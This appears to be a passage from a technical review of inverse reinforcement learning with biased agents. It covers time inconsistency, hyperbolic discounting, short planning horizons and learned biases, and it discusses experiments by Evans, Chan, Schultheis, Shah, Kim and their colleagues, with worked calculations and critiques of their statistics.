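In one experiment, an agent takes three walks, ending up twice at the donut chain and once at the café after a detour like Beth's. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, in the sense that the café has the higher total reward without discounting. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The probability of 0.59 rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy choices.

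### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the behaviour of the fictional agent and compared their explanations with the model's. The study did not infer any real person's rewards.

In one experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and then saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They rated four explanations that had been common in a pilot study. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

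People thought of temptation less often when they weren't shown the earlier walks. Another 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route, and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. This time the donut shops could differ in quality, and the agent might not know which restaurants were open. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences were more common than those based on time inconsistency. For Beth's route, someone might suggest that she was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched people's. Time inconsistency also ranked lower in the model, because a tempted agent takes these routes only if its rewards fall in a narrow range, as in the calculation above.

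Finally, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which food the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues compare the 54 per cent who chose the café with the model's 0.59. They give a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, but with 50 independent answers 7 points is one standard error. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent, so the result does not establish that most people would choose the café.

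The two figures also measure different things. If all 50 people had shared the model's confidence of 0.59 and named the likelier option, all 50 would have said the café. The experiment suggests that many people don't simply count choices when they judge what someone wants, but it cannot show that their judgements are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

### When a known bias helps

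Simulated agents let an experimenter check the inferred reward against the true one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses them to test whether a biased person is harder to learn from than an optimal one when the observer knows the bias exactly. It creates the biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Some agents overestimate their control over events or the chance of good outcomes, some choose noisily, and some look only a few steps ahead.

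The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Only three states gave a reward, and each reward had one of four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer applied Bayes' rule to these candidates. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than optimal behaviour did. Optimism, an illusion of control and Boltzmann noise helped most.

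Bias helps an observer infer rewards when it makes behaviour depend more on them. In a second test, on a 5 × 5 grid with holes in the ice, an optimal agent takes the same detour to a reward of 4 whether a nearer square is worth 0 or 1. An agent that plans only 5 steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, so the observer learns about that square's reward from the agent's route. In the earlier gym example, the naive person's decision to buy was informative for the same reason.

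Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge into the next lane while holding a target speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, then replans. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. The table shows how much information the observer gained about which one was true, and how well a separate algorithm recovered the reward.

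| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.386) | Similarity of recovered reward to the true one (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

At 7 steps, the driver behaves much the same whatever the reward. At 3 or 5 steps, a driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake. The information gains almost exactly match what we would expect if this behaviour split the four rewards into two pairs at 3 steps (0.693) and into three and one at 5 steps (0.562). Even the most informative driver's behaviour therefore revealed only which pair contained the true reward. The similarity scores are probably too high, because they come from a search that started at the true reward.

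These short-sighted drivers are time-inconsistent, because their cut-off moves each time they replan, and naive, because they do not foresee this. The agent that Chan and colleagues label hyperbolic, however, is not time-inconsistent in the same way. They take its rule from Alexander and Brown:

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(s,a,s') + V(s')}{1 + kV(s')}\right].$$

For a single reward $r$ that arrives after $n$ steps of waiting, this gives a value of $r/(1+nkr)$. The curve looks hyperbolic, but the reciprocal of the value is $1/r + nk$, so delaying every reward by the same number of steps adds the same amount to each reciprocal and never changes the order of the rewards. With $k$ below about 0.0009 per day, this agent prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, and also prefers \$110 tomorrow to \$100 today. With a larger $k$, it prefers the \$100 in both cases. No value of $k$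 produces the preference reversal that made hyperbolic discounting attractive as a model of people.

### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational with $\lambda = 0.1$. Its inferences became so poor that it would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

This can happen because they measured error by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer ends up giving to the true reward. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer who ignores the data has a loss of 4.16. One whose false model leads them to give the true reward a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a loss of 9.2. Log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer, even one that would lead to a sensible plan.

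Observers with a roughly correct model of the bias often did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of observers who knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength, and of those who mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. The result fits the proportional bound of Hong and colleagues. Using the wrong type of bias altogether is a much larger error.

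In all these tests, most of the information identifying the reward came from the short list of candidates and their known prior probabilities. Potential shaping, for example, causes no ambiguity if only one of the shaped rewards is on the list. The experiments show how much a bias helps an observer who already knows nearly everything about the reward.

### Inferring the discount function from known rewards

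Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, turned the problem round by assuming that the observer knows the reward and wants to learn the discount function. They worked in continuous time with a discount function that we can write as

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{(1+kt)^p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is ordinary hyperbolic discounting, and $p$ above 1 keeps values finite.

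They interpret $d(t)$ as the probability that rewards are still available at time $t$. Suppose the agent faces a constant risk of losing everything but does not know how large it is. The longer the agent survives, the smaller the risk is likely to be. For a suitable prior, the expected risk per unit of time is $pk/(1+kt)$. With $p=3$ and $k=1$, it falls from 3 at the start to 0.5 at time 5, so the agent becomes more patient.

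In one of the two simulated tasks, the agent either spends its income for an immediate reward or adds it to a bank balance that pays interest. The agent spends at first and later switches to saving, and the observer sees when it switches. The two actions must be equally good at that moment, so the algorithm searches for the $p$ and $k$ that make their values as close as possible at the observed times.

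We can solve a simplified version by hand, with a fixed interest rate $i$ and no limit on the balance. One unit of savings at time $t$ produces interest worth $i(1/k+t)/(p-1)$, while spending that unit is worth 1. The agent therefore switches at

$$t = \frac{p-1}{i} - \frac{1}{k}.$$

An agent with $p=3$ and $k=1$ switches at time 3 if the interest rate is 0.5, and so does an agent with $p=3.5$ and $k=0.5$. At an interest rate of 0.25, the first agent switches at time 7 and the second at time 8, so observing switching times at both rates identifies $p$ and $k$.

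This result requires the observer to know the reward. If spending a unit were worth an unknown amount $c$, the first term would become $c(p-1)/i$, and the observer could learn only the product $c(p-1)$. Someone with $p=3$ and $c=1$ switches at the same times as someone with $p=2$ and $c=2$.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated switching times with added noise. For each pair of parameters on a grid, they calculated how well it fitted the data and in which direction the algorithm would move from it. The fit was good near the true values, and the directions mostly pointed towards them. The researchers did not report final estimates with errors, and they left experiments with people for later work.

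Their agent is in effect resolute, because it always discounts from the same starting time. In the simplified problem with an interest rate of 0.5, a naive agent with the same discount function would always plan to start saving 3 time units later. It would therefore never start, and the observer would have no switching times to analyse.

More recent work still takes rewards as given. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a program to choose between questions that offer someone a smaller sum now or \$100 later, so that a few answers reveal as much as possible about how the person discounts. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) offers a new way to calculate good behaviour under non-exponential discounting, a calculation that an inference method would have to repeat many times.

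### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests whether a program can learn a person's unknown biases from enough examples. Its decision model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once trained, the network can be run backwards to find a reward that fits an observed policy.

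Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps, and tried two ways of supplying the missing information. In the first, they gave the program the true reward on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. It learned the planner from those and inferred the reward on the other 1,000. In the second, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

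The maps were random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The next table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred reward. "Exact planner" means the program replaced the network with an exact calculation for a nearly optimal agent.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
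|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias improved results much less than using an inexact network worsened them. Their results support this for the noise-free demonstrators, where the exact planner did best despite ignoring the bias. For the noisy demonstrators, the learned planner with known rewards scored about 50 points higher than the exact one. Over all twelve demonstrators, it averaged 90 per cent, compared with 72 for the exact planner. The exact planner might have done better with a more suitable noise level, but they did not test that.

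The program can score well without finding the true reward function. It mainly has to find the best square on the map, since an optimal planner can then go there and stay. Someone who eventually reaches that square reveals it even if they are tempted along the way, which may explain why ignoring time inconsistency lowered the score so little in the noise-free cases.

Shah and colleagues also removed the initial training on an optimal agent, so nothing constrained the planner to behave sensibly. The score then fell to 3 per cent for all twelve demonstrators. The identical scores suggest that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrations, and that the planner had learned to explain the behaviour without relying on the reward. This is close to the degenerate explanation in which the planner does the same thing whatever the reward.

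Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved but the rewards did not, it correctly predicted 71 per cent of the naive demonstrator's actions, compared with 62 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. The exact planner predicted only 25 per cent, although its inferred rewards were the most useful. (Several actions are often equally good on these maps, which makes prediction harder.) We therefore cannot judge an inferred reward by how well the fitted model predicts behaviour.

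The assumption that one planner fits many tasks is also hard to defend for people, given the earlier evidence that students' present bias differed between work and money.

### Recent experiments with people

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report an experiment that infers rewards from the choices of real present-biased people. The closest is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which models limited foresight rather than present bias. It uses data from 52 people who guided a figure across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars in a driving game.

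The method trains several policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. A second program then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. On traffic scenes not used in training, the method predicted 65 per cent of actions in the crossing task, compared with 55 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the driving game, the figures were 72 and 63 per cent.

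Kim and colleagues found that allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions, while the inferred reward remained consistent with the one from the standard method. They had no independent measure of each person's true reward, and the results of Shah and colleagues show that better predictions do not establish that the inferred reward is right.

To separate the reward from foresight, the experiments assumed that every policy uses the same reward and that this reward contains no shaping term. The second assumption is a convention for choosing one reward from a set of indistinguishable ones.

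The inferred foresight also may not measure how far ahead a person looks. Each policy uses a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond its last step. If these estimates were exact, all the policies would have the same aim, however many steps they added up, so the differences between them depend partly on errors in the estimates. However, Kim and colleagues found that measures based on foresight correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsive action, which is some evidence that the measures capture a real difference between people.

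Most of these methods also assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies how to infer a reward from the choices of someone who is still learning how to get it. Modelling a gym-goer who slowly realises that they never follow through on their plans would require this kind of method, because they would begin as a naive agent and end up closer to a sophisticated one.
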